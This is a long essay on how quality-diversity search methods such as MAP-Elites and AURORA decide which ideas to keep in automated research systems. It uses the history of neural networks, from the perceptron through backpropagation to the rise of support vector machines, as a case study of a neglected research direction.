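# Neglected research paradigms and the limits of diversity within a model's conceptual space

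## How a search for variety decides which ideas to keep

Quality-diversity search is a family of search methods that build a collection of many different solutions, each the best found so far of its kind. Researchers in robotics and evolutionary computation developed it in the 2010s. Automated research systems, in which a language model proposes ideas and a test or a second model scores them, now use it to avoid settling too early on one line of work. Settling early can be a mistake because some research directions that most experts thought unpromising later succeeded, most notably neural networks, which went out of favour twice before they became the basis of modern AI. Would a search that measures variety by features a model has learned have kept such directions, or would it have discarded them as poor?

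A research direction is a line of work with its own methods and assumptions. A few directions grow into paradigms, the shared methods, problems and standards that organise a field's work. Because the field's standards are part of its current paradigm, a new direction usually has to meet the standards of the paradigm it might one day replace.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden gave the term "conceptual space" its meaning in studies of creativity. Her essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010) describes conceptual spaces as structured styles of thought that people pick up from their culture, such as a theory in chemistry, a way of writing fugues or a school of cooking. According to her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), a set of mostly unspoken rules defines each space, much as a grammar defines the sentences of a language.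 People can explore a space by finding ideas that its rules already allow, or transform it by changing or dropping a rule, which makes possible ideas that nobody could have produced before. In her example, the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé had to change the rule that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms before he could describe benzene as a ring. He replaced "string" with "closed curve", which opened up aromatic chemistry.

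The line between exploration and transformation is blurry, as Boden concedes, since any rule change, however trivial, permits something new. The computer scientist Alan Bundy took this further in a comment on the National Humanities Center essay. He argued that each space has a "meta-space" of rules for changing its rules, so transforming the space amounts to exploring the meta-space, and that when a computer does this, a programmer has nearly always built the meta-space in advance. Boden had already answered a version of this objection by saying that exploration keeps all the starting rules and transformation does not. Her answer does not refute Bundy's point about the programmer, which also applies to the learned descriptors discussed below.

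The term can be applied to a model, whose conceptual space is the set of ideas and distinctions that it can represent and work with. Boden also observes that a transformed space can be so shocking that fellow scientists see no value in the new idea. Her example is Ignaz Semmelweis, whose colleagues reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands. A low score from competent judges is therefore weak evidence against an idea that transforms a conceptual space, whether it comes from a person or a model.

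### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

Most search programs work towards a goal by making small changes to the best solutions found so far and keeping whatever scores better. This method fails when reaching the goal requires first moving away from it. For example, a maze robot scored on how close it finishes to the exit will drive into the dead end nearest the exit and stay there.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, dropped the goal altogether. Their method, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving unlike anything the search has produced before. For a maze robot, "behaviour" meant the spot where it finished. The program measures how empty the neighbourhood of that spot is by taking the average distance to the k nearest earlier results:

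ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new candidate, μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours in the current population and in a permanent archive, and ρ is the candidate's novelty. If ρ exceeds a set threshold, the candidate enters the archive. The most novel candidates become parents of the next generation, regardless of how close they came to the exit. In the maze, the method reached the exit in significantly fewer trials than the same program did when it selected for closeness to the exit. In a second task, it produced two-legged walkers that went further.

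What the search keeps depends a good deal on how it measures distance. Two robots stuck in the same corner count as alike even if they took different routes, because the measure ignores the route. Lehman and Stanley warn that the measure has to capture the differences in behaviour that researchers want to detect.

Novelty search has no preference for doing a thing well. Quality-diversity methods put that preference back, but only among candidates of the same kind. The best-known of them is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) set out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user supplies two functions. One gives each candidate a quality score, a single number that may come from a test or from a model judge (a language model used to score ideas). The other gives it a descriptor, a list of numbers or labels that says what kind of thing the candidate is. For a robot design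 the score might be speed and the descriptor height and weight. The set of all possible descriptor values is the descriptor space, and the user divides it into cells. After filling some cells from a batch of random candidates, the program repeats five steps:

1. It picks an occupied cell at random and takes the candidate stored there, the incumbent, as a parent.
2. It makes a changed copy of the parent. In robotics the change is a random mutation or a mixture of two parents. In an automated research system the generator is often a language model that rewrites an idea.
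3. It computes the copy's descriptor and quality score.
4. It finds the cell into which that descriptor falls.
5. If the cell is empty, it stores the copy there. If the cell has an incumbent, the copy replaces it only if the copy's score is higher. The program discards the loser.

The stored candidates form the archive. A slow, heavy robot never competes with a fast, light one, and ranking all designs by speed would reveal little about the best heavy one. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, defines the aim as finding, for every descriptor value b, the candidate θ with the highest score f(θ) among those whose descriptor is b.

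Keeping weak candidates also has a practical use. Mouret and Clune used MAP-Elites to evolve small neural networks that recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina, sorting them into a 512 by 512 grid by wiring cost and modularity. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites found better single networks than a conventional program that looked only for the best one. The researchers traced the ancestry of four of the final networks and found that the lineages had often passed through distant parts of the grid. They called these experiments preliminary, but later work on other problems has had similar results.

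A single number sums up how well an archive is doing. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, define it as

QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₜ

where t is the number of cells and Qᵢ is the best score found in cell i, with 0 for an empty cell. Provided that scores are positive, the formula treats weak newcomers generously. A candidate scoring 0.40 in an empty cell adds 0.40 to the total, while raising an incumbent from 0.80 to 0.85 adds only 0.05. By this measure an archive gains more from a poor example of a new kind than from polishing a good example of an old one.

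The search keeps a weaker solution only when it differs from better ones in a way the descriptor measures. Pugh and colleagues tested this with maze robots and a descriptor that recorded which way a robot mostly faced during each fifth of its trial, which gave 1,024 cells. On an easy maze, most runs of MAP-Elites came near the maximum total score of 1,024,000. Three did much worse, the lowest at about 421,000, even though each had filled every cell. Many of the stored robots had spent the whole trial driving around inside the first trap, facing in every possible sequence of directions. On two harder mazes, every method whose search for variety relied on this descriptor alone was worse at finding a way out than a program that only rewarded robots for getting closer to the exit. Methods that used the robot's final position, alone or as a second descriptor, did far better than that program.

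### Descriptors that a model learns

In all of these experiments, a person chose the descriptor. That requires knowing beforehand which differences matter, and nobody knows this for future research. The obvious remedy is to have a model learn the descriptor from data.

AURORA, the system that Grillotti and Cully (2021) describe in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, does this for simulated robots. The program runs each candidate and records raw sensory data. For a six-legged robot, the data is a picture from an overhead camera, made up of 12,288 numbers. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer, then compresses the data. The middle layer has to hold a short code (ten numbers by default) from which the rest of the network can rebuild the picture, and AURORA uses that code as the descriptor.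 During the search, the program retrains the autoencoder on the data from every candidate then in the archive and recomputes their descriptors. It does this at rounds 10, 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on, at widening intervals because the contents of the archive change more slowly as the search goes on.

AURORA has no fixed grid. It admits a candidate if its descriptor lies further than a distance d from its nearest neighbour in the archive; a candidate that lies closer can get in only by replacing a similar, weaker one. A learned code has no natural scale, so the program adjusts d as it goes:

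d ← d · (1 + K · (archive size − target size))

with K a small positive constant. When the archive is too full, d grows and admission gets harder. At regular intervals the program takes every candidate out and tries to put each one back under the current d. Some do not get back in.

The learned descriptors captured differences that the human-chosen ones had missed. When the descriptor was the robot's final position, the search found ways to walk to many places. When it was a learned code of more than two numbers, the search also found many more final postures, and in some runs the robot learned to roll onto its back. A code of only two numbers produced fewer postures than the longer codes but still reached a similar variety of final positions, because it had little room to record the robot's posture in addition to its position.

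Two features of this procedure are relevant to neglected directions. First, the autoencoder trains only on what is already in the archive, so the differences it learns to represent depend on which candidates earlier versions of the descriptor let in. Second, the descriptor depends on the order of training. In a maze task, Grillotti and Cully found that a two-number code built up by successive retraining put some robots far apart although they had finished almost side by side. An autoencoder trained from scratch on the same final archive gave a more coherent map. Bundy's point about the programmer also applies here. AURORA changes its descriptor space as it runs, but always by the same procedure, which favours whatever helps to rebuild the sensory data and doesn't consider whether a difference will matter later.

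Later methods bias the learned space towards what already works. In a 2022 extension, *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, Grillotti and Cully keep a list of candidates that have proved useful for a task. They divide every distance measured from a newcomer by r, the newcomer's average distance to its nearest neighbours on that list. A newcomer is therefore admitted if it is further than d · r from the nearest stored candidate, rather than further than d. If it is four times as far from the proven solutions as another newcomer, it has to differ from its stored neighbours by four times as much. This is a sensible use of limited space for a robot with a known task, but it makes a research direction harder to admit when nobody has yet shown its worth.

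AutoQD, by Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), also avoids hand-chosen descriptors. It starts from a policy's occupancy measure, a record of how often the policy visits each combination of situation and action, with later visits counting for less. Under standard assumptions, two different policies never share an occupancy measure, so this step loses no information about behaviour. AutoQD then turns each measure into a long list of numbers, so that the distance between two lists approximates the difference between the two behaviours. It projects these lists down to a few dimensions, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The projection keeps the directions in which policies vary most and gives more weight to policies with higher scores, so differences found only among poor policies have little influence on the final descriptor. Quality therefore helps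 to define the cells in AutoQD, whereas in MAP-Elites it only decides which solution occupies each cell.

When the candidates are texts, a language model can supply the descriptor. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) uses MAP-Elites to evolve mathematics problems for training a language model. One model sorts the problems by setting, such as "professional" or "recreational", and the model in training rewrites problems to fill weak categories. The quality score is learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model in training solves the problem. The score is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. Röpke and colleagues welcome the zero score at p = 0 because it removes malformed problems that have no solution. But a sound problem that the model cannot yet solve also scores zero, much as a research direction would if nobody could make it work with present methods.

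### The basic limit

All of these systems share a restriction. If a rule's only information about each candidate x, past or present, is its descriptor d(x) and its score q(x), the rule cannot protect a difference that the descriptor omits. This holds however elaborate the rule is, and even if it uses random numbers.

The proof is short. Let x and y be two candidates that differ in some respect that d leaves out, with d(x) = d(y) and q(x) = q(y). Submit x to the rule, with a given archive and given random numbers, and note the decision. Now submit y in its place and leave everything else unchanged. The rule receives exactly the same input as before, so it returns the same decision. Whatever it does with x, it does with y, and the difference between them cannot have been the reason. ∎

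The result is harsher for MAP-Elites, where x and y compete even if their descriptors differ, as long as both fall into the same cell. If q(x) < q(y), y replaces x or keeps it out of the cell, however deeply the two differ. In research, a descriptor that records topic and application but not the underlying method will put a new method and the standard one in the same cell, and MAP-Elites will usually keep the standard one because it has had years of refinement.

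A descriptor can protect a difference without naming it if it includes a feature that reliably goes along with that difference. Even without such a feature, x may survive by luck or because no rival has reached its cell. Rules that protect low scorers, such as a second place in each cell for a weaker candidate, improve those odds, but unless they bring in further information, they improve them equally for every candidate with the same descriptor and score. How often the limit matters in practice is an empirical question. It mattered for the six-legged robot with its two-number code and in experiments with Lenia, a family of cellular automata.

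Pure novelty search never ranks candidates by score, so a low score cannot count against one. But if a candidate has the same descriptor as something already in the archive, its distance to that neighbour is zero, and a few more such neighbours bring its novelty to zero.

An archive that keeps everything, on the other hand, needs no descriptor, but it gives no guidance about which candidate to work on next. Suppose that the archive grows by one candidate per step and that the program picks one parent per step at random. When the archive holds n candidates, each has a 1/n chance of being picked. Between the thousandth step and the millionth, the program will pick a given early candidate about ln(1,000,000/1,000) ≈ 7 times on average, out of 999,000 picks. Similarly, a library that never discards a book still has the neglected paper on its shelves, but hardly anyone reads it. If the program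 instead favours some candidates over others, it needs a rule for choosing them, and if that rule uses descriptors and scores, the limit applies to the choice of parents.

### Six conditions for survival

A candidate direction has to meet all six conditions to survive the loop.

1. *Generated.* The generator has to propose the direction at all. A cell may stay empty because nothing could fill it, but also, as Mouret and Clune note, because the search never happens to produce a candidate that would. Language models have habits that make the second reason a live one. In the October 2026 version of their study, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, asked 35 models to invent concepts by joining unrelated things, and one invention in five reused at least two properties that another model had invented for the same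 item. Human volunteers scored lower than nearly every model, yet their answers came from different regions of meaning. The tasks were far from research proposals, so the figure shows a tendency and not its size in science.

2. *Distinguished.* The descriptor has to place the direction apart from stronger rivals. This is where the basic limit applies.

3. *Admitted.* On arrival the direction has to find an empty cell or beat the incumbent, and it has to pass any filter that comes first. Some systems set a minimum score. Röpke and colleagues instead turn away rewritten problems whose wording is too close to that of the parent.

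4. *Retained.* Having got in, it has to hold its cell against later arrivals. A weak candidate that reaches an empty cell early may stay for a long time or for one round, depending on when a better one of the same kind turns up.

5. *Developed.* The search has to choose it as a parent often enough, and make changes good enough, for it to improve. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues point out that with random choice each candidate's chance falls as the archive grows. The changes matter as much as the number of turns. If every small alteration makes a direction worse before a large one makes it better, step 5 of MAP-Elites throws away each intermediate version that falls into the same cell, and Pugh and colleagues name this as a way in which the search can stall.

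6. *Preserved over time.* The archive's own rules can change under the direction. When AURORA retrains, two candidates that used to lie far apart may come out as neighbours, and when d rises, some fail to get back in. Grillotti and Cully found that leaving 500 rounds between these readmissions, where their default was far shorter, led to sharp drops in variety, because d had climbed too far in the meantime. The mathematics archive of Röpke and colleagues has a different hazard: to stop errors from piling up, the program periodically overwrites a few cells with clean problems from the original set.

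The fourth and sixth conditions are easy to confuse. A direction fails the fourth when the search finds a better direction of the same kind and the rules haven't changed. It fails the sixth when the rules, the descriptor or the archive have changed, even though the search has found no better direction of that kind.

A direction has to meet all six conditions, so moderate odds at each stage give poor odds overall. If a direction had an 80% chance of meeting each condition, given that it had met the earlier ones, it would meet all six about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The 80% figure is only illustrative. In practice the chances will vary widely between conditions, so it is useful to find out which condition was the hardest to meet in any historical case.

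### Three directions with invented scores

A small example with invented numbers shows how the second and third conditions work. Suppose a field has three research directions, A, B and C, and a judge scores them 0.80, 0.75 and 0.40. The archive keeps one direction per cell.

| Arrangement | Directions kept | Archive's total score |
|---|---|---|
| A alone in one cell; B and C share another | A, B | 1.55 |
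| A, B and C each in a cell of their own | A, B, C | 1.95 |
| Each in a cell of its own, with a minimum score of 0.5 | A, B | 1.55 |

In the first arrangement, the descriptor puts B and C in the same cell. If C arrives first, it stays only until B replaces it. The second arrangement uses the same scores and replacement rule but a finer descriptor that separates B from C. C now stays, even though it scores half as much as A, because it never competes with A.

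C's progress depends on how often it is chosen as a parent. Suppose each attempt to develop C succeeds and adds 0.05 to its score, while A has reached its ceiling. C then needs nine turns as a parent to overtake A. If parents are chosen at random, nine turns take about 27 rounds with three directions in the archive and about 27,000 rounds with 3,000 occupied cells. In the larger archive, a project limited to 10,000 rounds would most likely end with C still looking like the weakest of the three.

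The minimum score in the third arrangement cancels the benefit of the finer descriptor. It removes C before the search compares ideas within a cell, so C's cell stays empty even though the search has nothing better to put there. A designer might well add such a minimum to avoid storing and developing bad ideas, and most of the ideas it excluded would be bad. But C is only two successful changes short of 0.5, and those changes never happen because the search takes its parents from the archive, which doesn't contain C.

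## Neural networks from the perceptron to backpropagation, 1958 to 1986

Around 1970, neural networks were in much the same position as direction C in the example above, with low scores and hardly anyone working to raise them. A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections, and it learns by changing the weights. Researchers could reliably train networks with one layer of adjustable weights, but they had no reliable way to train the multi-layer networks on which modern AI depends, and most had stopped looking for one.

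### The perceptron and its learning rule

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network that learns to sort patterns. Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the researchers involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, which describes the perceptron and its later history in detail. The first version, the Mark 1, had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight output units. Each association unit received signals from a random selection of sensors through fixed connections. Only the weights between the association units and the outputs could change, so the machine had a single adjustable layer.

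An output unit multiplies each incoming signal vᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. It produces 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. After each training example, Rosenblatt's rule changes every weight by

Δwᵢ = η · (t − o) · vᵢ

where t is the correct answer, o is the unit's answer and η is a small positive constant. A correct answer changes nothing. If the unit should have produced 1 and didn't, the weights on its active inputs go up; if it produced 1 wrongly, they go down. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that if any setting of the weights performs a classification, the rule will find one in a finite number of steps.

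Some classifications have no such setting. The simplest is exclusive-or (XOR), where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ would have to satisfy four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so the fourth condition fails.

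Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output removes the difficulty. In one such network, both inputs reach the output with weight 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5. The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and it then sends −2 to the output. The total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output correctly stays off.

At Stanford, the engineer Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff published a slightly different rule in 1960. They measured the error on the weighted sum s, before the threshold turns it into 0 or 1:

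Δwᵢ = η · (t − s) · vᵢ

Under the least mean squares (LMS) rule, the size of the correction now depends on the size of the error, and the corrections move towards the smallest average squared error. LMS stayed in use longer than the perceptron and later became the starting point for backpropagation.

### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

The limits of a single layer were no secret. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate them, and Rosenblatt's own book of 1962 listed fifteen open problems. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT turned the suspected weaknesses into theorems in *Perceptrons* (1969). They reasoned that a perceptron is interesting only if it can reach a verdict on a whole picture by adding up local evidence, so they asked how many points of the picture a single association unit has to see. The largest number that any unit sees is the perceptron's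 order. As Olazaran reports, they established two main limits:

- *Parity.* To tell whether the number of black points is odd or even, at least one association unit has to see every point in the picture.
- *Connectedness.* To tell whether the black points form one connected figure, the order has to grow without limit as the picture grows.

A short proof covers perceptrons whose association units each see only a small patch. Take a long figure in two separate pieces, drawn so that a small change at either end joins the pieces, while changing both ends leaves two pieces again. The ends are so far apart that no unit sees both. Let L be the weighted evidence from units that see the left end, R the evidence from those that see the right end, and M the evidence from the rest. L′ and R′ are the values after a change. To classify the first three figures correctly, the perceptron needs

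L + M + R ≤ θ, L′ + M + R > θ, L + M + R′ > θ

The first and third conditions give R′ > R, so L′ + M + R′ > L′ + M + R > θ, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected. This is the same argument as for XOR, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs. Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary serial computer could solve both problems with simple programs and, for connectedness, very little memory.

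Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several adjustable layers. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. They also allowed that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem for such networks.

The lack of a training method was nevertheless a serious objection. Hawkins had already noted that networks with hidden units can compute any logical function, but a network that can represent a function can't necessarily learn it. Both learning rules need a correct answer t for every unit they adjust, and nobody knows the correct answer for a hidden unit. Setting the weights by hand would give up the main advantage networks had over programs. Rosenblatt had proposed a "back-propagating error correction procedure" in 1962, which passed errors from the outputs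 back towards the sensors, but he had no theory of how well it would perform. The on-off threshold made training harder, because a small change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged and so doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weight.

### Money, and how three groups stopped

From the start, neural networks competed publicly with symbolic AI, which builds programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, for instance to prove theorems or play chess. In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funded the perceptron, presented it to the press with a computer simulation that distinguished squares on the left of a field from squares on the right in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Symbolic AI researchers accused Rosenblatt of extravagant claims, though Olazaran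 points out that Rosenblatt openly described the machine's failures in his technical writing.

The dispute over neural networks was partly about money. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted that "some hostility" lay behind the research for *Perceptrons*, and that he and Minsky had thought network projects were wasting funds and effort. Olazaran, using figures from the historian James Fleck, reports that the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) supplied some 75% of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. ARPA concentrated its support in a few centres of symbolic AI, and this support also gave them the best access to computers. Marvin Denicoff, then an official at the Office of Naval Research (ONR), recalled that ONR could offer sums of $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions.

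Widrow's group at Stanford was the first to stop working on neural networks, around 1965. It had built the Madaline, a machine with 1,000 adjustable weights, and had spent years trying and failing to train a second layer. Widrow told Olazaran that this failure, if anything, was why the group left the field. By then, the learning rule it had used in its networks was working very well in antennas.

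A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had built Minos, the largest network machine of the period, with 6,600 adjustable weights. The US Army was its main funder from 1960. By 1966 the money was running out, and the group could not train a second layer either. They hired one of Minsky's former students, who taught them LISP, the programming language of symbolic AI. The group also proposed a mobile robot called Shakey. Charles Rosen, who led the proposal, remembered needing up to two years to persuade ARPA, partly because some people there disliked perceptrons.

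Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons at Cornell until he died in a boating accident in 1971. He worked there on Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, but failed to attract ARPA money. Richard O'Brien, a Cornell colleague, said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had recently received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants. O'Brien blamed their disappearance on the Mansfield Amendment, which required military research funded from 1970 to have a direct military use. Denicoff, however, recalled that Rosenblatt was already unable to raise larger sums well before 1969. Olazaran found little documentation of Rosenblatt's later funding, so it is hard to choose between the two accounts.

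### Was the judgement sensible?

The dates support the view that researchers judged the evidence sensibly. Two of the three groups left at least two years before *Perceptrons* appeared, after trying hard to solve the problem themselves. Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Minos, told Wenz (*We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, 2017) that the field declined mainly because nobody could train networks with several layers; Minsky's results covered only a special category of perceptrons. Patrick Winston of MIT told Wenz that there were no impressive results until computers improved, which had happened only in the previous ten years. On this view, a funder in 1966 had little reason to pay for more of this research.

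Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, defends the opposing view, that people used the book to close a question that was still open. According to the official history, Minsky and Papert had shown that progress was impossible and that researchers had to abandon the approach. Olazaran argues that this history grew out of symbolic AI's need for legitimacy as it became an established field. The thesis gives the example of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, symbolic AI pioneers who in 1976 cited the lack of competing hypotheses as the main further evidence for their own, though that lack was partly a result of where funding had gone.

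Minsky and Papert's later comments lend this some support. In 1981 Minsky recalled that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". In 1988 Papert conceded that people had read the book as proof that the network approach was dead, when it had demonstrated "something much less than this". He blamed AI's habit of looking for one universal mechanism, and said the book's purpose had been to find out which tasks suit which machines.

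Olazaran's method favours the second view. He assumes in his thesis that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute, so he was bound to find that something else had settled this one. But the argument that people concluded more than the theorems proved doesn't depend on that assumption. Minsky and Papert's theorems concerned one layer, and they labelled their opinion about several layers as a guess. Cutting spending on network machines in the mid-1960s was reasonable, but the evidence did not justify treating the whole approach as refuted after 1969.

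Slow computers explain less of the delay than Winston suggests. Papert, belittling the new networks of the 1980s, told Olazaran that anybody could have run the published experiments without much funding, even in the 1960s. One of these experiments trained a small network on XOR in 2,232 repetitions. If Papert was right, a cheap experiment that would have answered the 1969 question went undone for well over a decade. Larger and more useful networks did require better machines.

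### Where the work survived

*Between the Booms*, a history column in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s. Work on them continued in engineering schools, psychology and neuroscience, where researchers had different goals.

Signal engineers wanted devices that adjusted themselves to changing conditions. Widrow's antennas learned to suppress a jamming signal, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used adaptive filters to correct distortion and cancel echoes on telephone lines. By Widrow's account, such a filter let a line carry four times as much data without loss of reliability. Each filter was in effect a single unit with its threshold removed, trained by LMS. This work did not require computing parity or connectedness. Widrow's group renamed its basic unit, the Adaline, from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element"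 after neurons had gone out of fashion. Signal engineers kept the learning rule but not the attempt to train several layers.

Researchers who modelled memory and perception wanted their models to resemble brains or human behaviour. By that standard, some of the perceptron's failures were acceptable. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to Minsky and Papert in 1970 that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so a model of human vision need not do so either. During the 1970s, James Anderson, Teuvo Kohonen and David Willshaw studied networks that recall a whole memory from a part of it, and Christoph von der Malsburg and Stephen Grossberg studied networks that organise themselves without a teacher. In Britain, James Lighthill's 1973 report on AI, which led to cuts in robotics, treated computer models of the nervous system as a separate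 category. Lighthill thought their success would depend on close ties with psychology and neurobiology.

In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima published the neocognitron in 1980. It alternated layers of units that detect a feature with layers that respond to the feature even when it has moved slightly, an arrangement that neuroscientists had proposed for the cat's visual cortex. It could recognise a simple pattern after a shift in position, which Rosenblatt's basic perceptron could not do because it classed pictures by how much they overlapped and treated a square on the left and a square on the right as unrelated. Fukushima trained several layers without backpropagation, by strengthening the connections of the units that responded most strongly.

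The physicist John Hopfield made networks attractive to physicists in 1982. In a Hopfield network the connection between any two units has the same weight in both directions, which makes it possible to define an energy

E = −½ · Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where sᵢ is the state of unit i and the sum runs over all pairs of different units, counted in both orders. With thresholds at zero, updating one unit at a time never raises E, so the network settles into a low point, and each low point can serve as a stored memory. Physicists already knew how to analyse systems of this kind. Hopfield told Olazaran that it was hard to separate the effect of the mathematics from the advantage of being "a decently known physicist". A later textbook estimated that Hopfield and a few early converts had recruited about a third of the people in the field by the start of 1986.

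David Rumelhart, Donald Norman and other psychologists turned to networks because they had found that symbolic models explained poorly how people cope with errors and incomplete information. In 1981 they formed the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group in San Diego with researchers who had kept working on networks, including Geoffrey Hinton. Years before anyone could build such a system, Norman had listed properties that a model of the mind should have, such as losing performance gradually when damaged. The PDP networks had these properties, even though the psychologists had not chosen them with networks in mind.

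In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation as a generalisation of LMS. They replaced the on-off threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a small change in any weight produces a small change in the output. The error signal for an output unit with output o is then

δ = o · (1 − o) · (t − o)

and a hidden unit j takes its error signal from the units k to which it sends signals:

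δⱼ = oⱼ · (1 − oⱼ) · Σ δₖ wⱼₖ

Backpropagation changes each weight by the product of the learning rate η, the receiving unit's error signal and the sending unit's output. A hidden unit doesn't need a target output of its own, because the algorithm uses the errors of later units to calculate how the hidden unit's output should change.

Others had already worked out the underlying method for different purposes. In a 1970 master's thesis, the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa showed how to estimate rounding errors by working backwards through a calculation to find how much each step affects the result. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, developed a similar technique in the early 1970s and wanted to apply it to neural networks. By Werbos's account, Minsky objected that every neural modeller knew that neurons follow an on-off model. Minsky told Olazaran that the proposal had seemed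 impractical because the method learned slowly and was likely to get stuck. In Boden's terms, the on-off neuron was one of the rules of the conceptual space, and Werbos proposed to drop it. The Harvard committee wanted a more substantial thesis, so Werbos applied the method to political forecasting in 1974. Rumelhart said that the PDP group heard of this work only well after publishing its own.

Backpropagation reopened the question that Minsky and Papert had left, although networks were to lose favour again after 1995.

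### The six conditions in 1970: the author's analysis

The historians cited here don't use the six survival conditions, so what follows is the author's own judgement. Suppose an archive of AI research in 1970 had scored the quality of each research direction only by its demonstrated progress on the problems most AI researchers then cared about. Would it have kept the attempt to train networks with several layers?

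The direction had met the first condition, since Rosenblatt, Widrow and the SRI group had all proposed and tried it. But the generator had not yet produced a working version, which required both smooth units and a way of passing errors backwards. Either alone would probably have raised the score very little.

The descriptor would have determined whether the archive separated the direction from its rivals. If the cells recorded only the task, networks would have competed for the machine vision cell with symbolic programs, which the SRI researchers themselves had come to prefer. If the cells also separated networks from programs, the network cell would probably have gone to single-layer networks, which had a convergence theorem and useful applications. The direction would have had its own cell only if the descriptor also recorded the number of trainable layers. Hawkins had published that distinction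 in 1961, so a designer could have included it, although many readers of *Perceptrons* ignored it.

The direction could have met the third and fourth conditions with any score if it had a cell of its own, but a minimum score would have kept it out. AI had something close to such a minimum as early as 1963, when *Computers and Thought*, the main collection of early AI papers, left out neural networks because their progress was "barely discernible".

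Development looks like the hardest condition to meet. Years of failed attempts to train a second layer had barely raised the score, so a search that favours high-scoring parents would have moved to other approaches, as ARPA did. MAP-Elites chooses parents at random, so it would have occasionally returned to training a second layer. The sixth condition was also at risk, because AI researchers were redefining their field in a way that excluded networks. The equivalent in an archive would be retraining the descriptor on a collection that had already lost most of its networks.

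The separate communities made up for several of these failures. Psychologists and neuroscientists scored networks by different criteria and kept developing them, which met the fourth, fifth and sixth conditions. Engineers preserved LMS, and mathematicians working on other problems supplied much of what the generator had failed to produce. A single archive could partly imitate this by searching in several descriptor spaces, but it would also need more than one quality score.

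Separation also slowed progress. The pieces of backpropagation existed by the mid-1970s, but in fields whose researchers rarely read each other's work, and about ten years passed before the PDP group put them together again. The communities also kept some directions that would fail. In the late 1960s ONR declined to fund Rosenblatt's large perceptrons but continued to fund smaller projects, including experiments on transferring memories between rats, which came to nothing.

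## Neural networks out of favour again, 1995 to 2012

Backpropagation kept neural networks in favour for about ten years after 1986. By the mid-1990s they had a rival, the support vector machine (SVM), which was easier to train, had a better theory behind it and required less expert judgement to use. Many machine learning researchers switched to SVMs and related methods. Neural networks lost favour even though they now worked, which put them in a much stronger position than in 1970. From 1996, American banks were using them to read cheques.

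### What support vector machines offered

The two methods were developed partly in the same place, AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey. Vladimir Vapnik, who developed the theory of SVMs, worked there, as did Yann LeCun, who developed the best networks for reading handwriting. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, written there by LeCun, Jackel, Vapnik and eight others, compared several ways of recognising handwritten digits.

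An SVM separates two classes of examples with a boundary that stays as far as possible from both. Each training example is a list of numbers xᵢ with a label yᵢ, which is +1 or −1. Training means choosing weights w and an offset b to

minimise ½‖w‖² + C · Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The margin, the empty strip between the classes, has width 2/‖w‖, so smaller weights give a wider margin. Each ξᵢ measures how far example i falls on the wrong side of its edge of the margin, and the constant C sets the penalty for these violations.

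Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, which means that it can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best solution. Two researchers who use the same data and settings therefore get the same machine. A neural network's error surface can have many local minima, and the result depends on the random initial weights.

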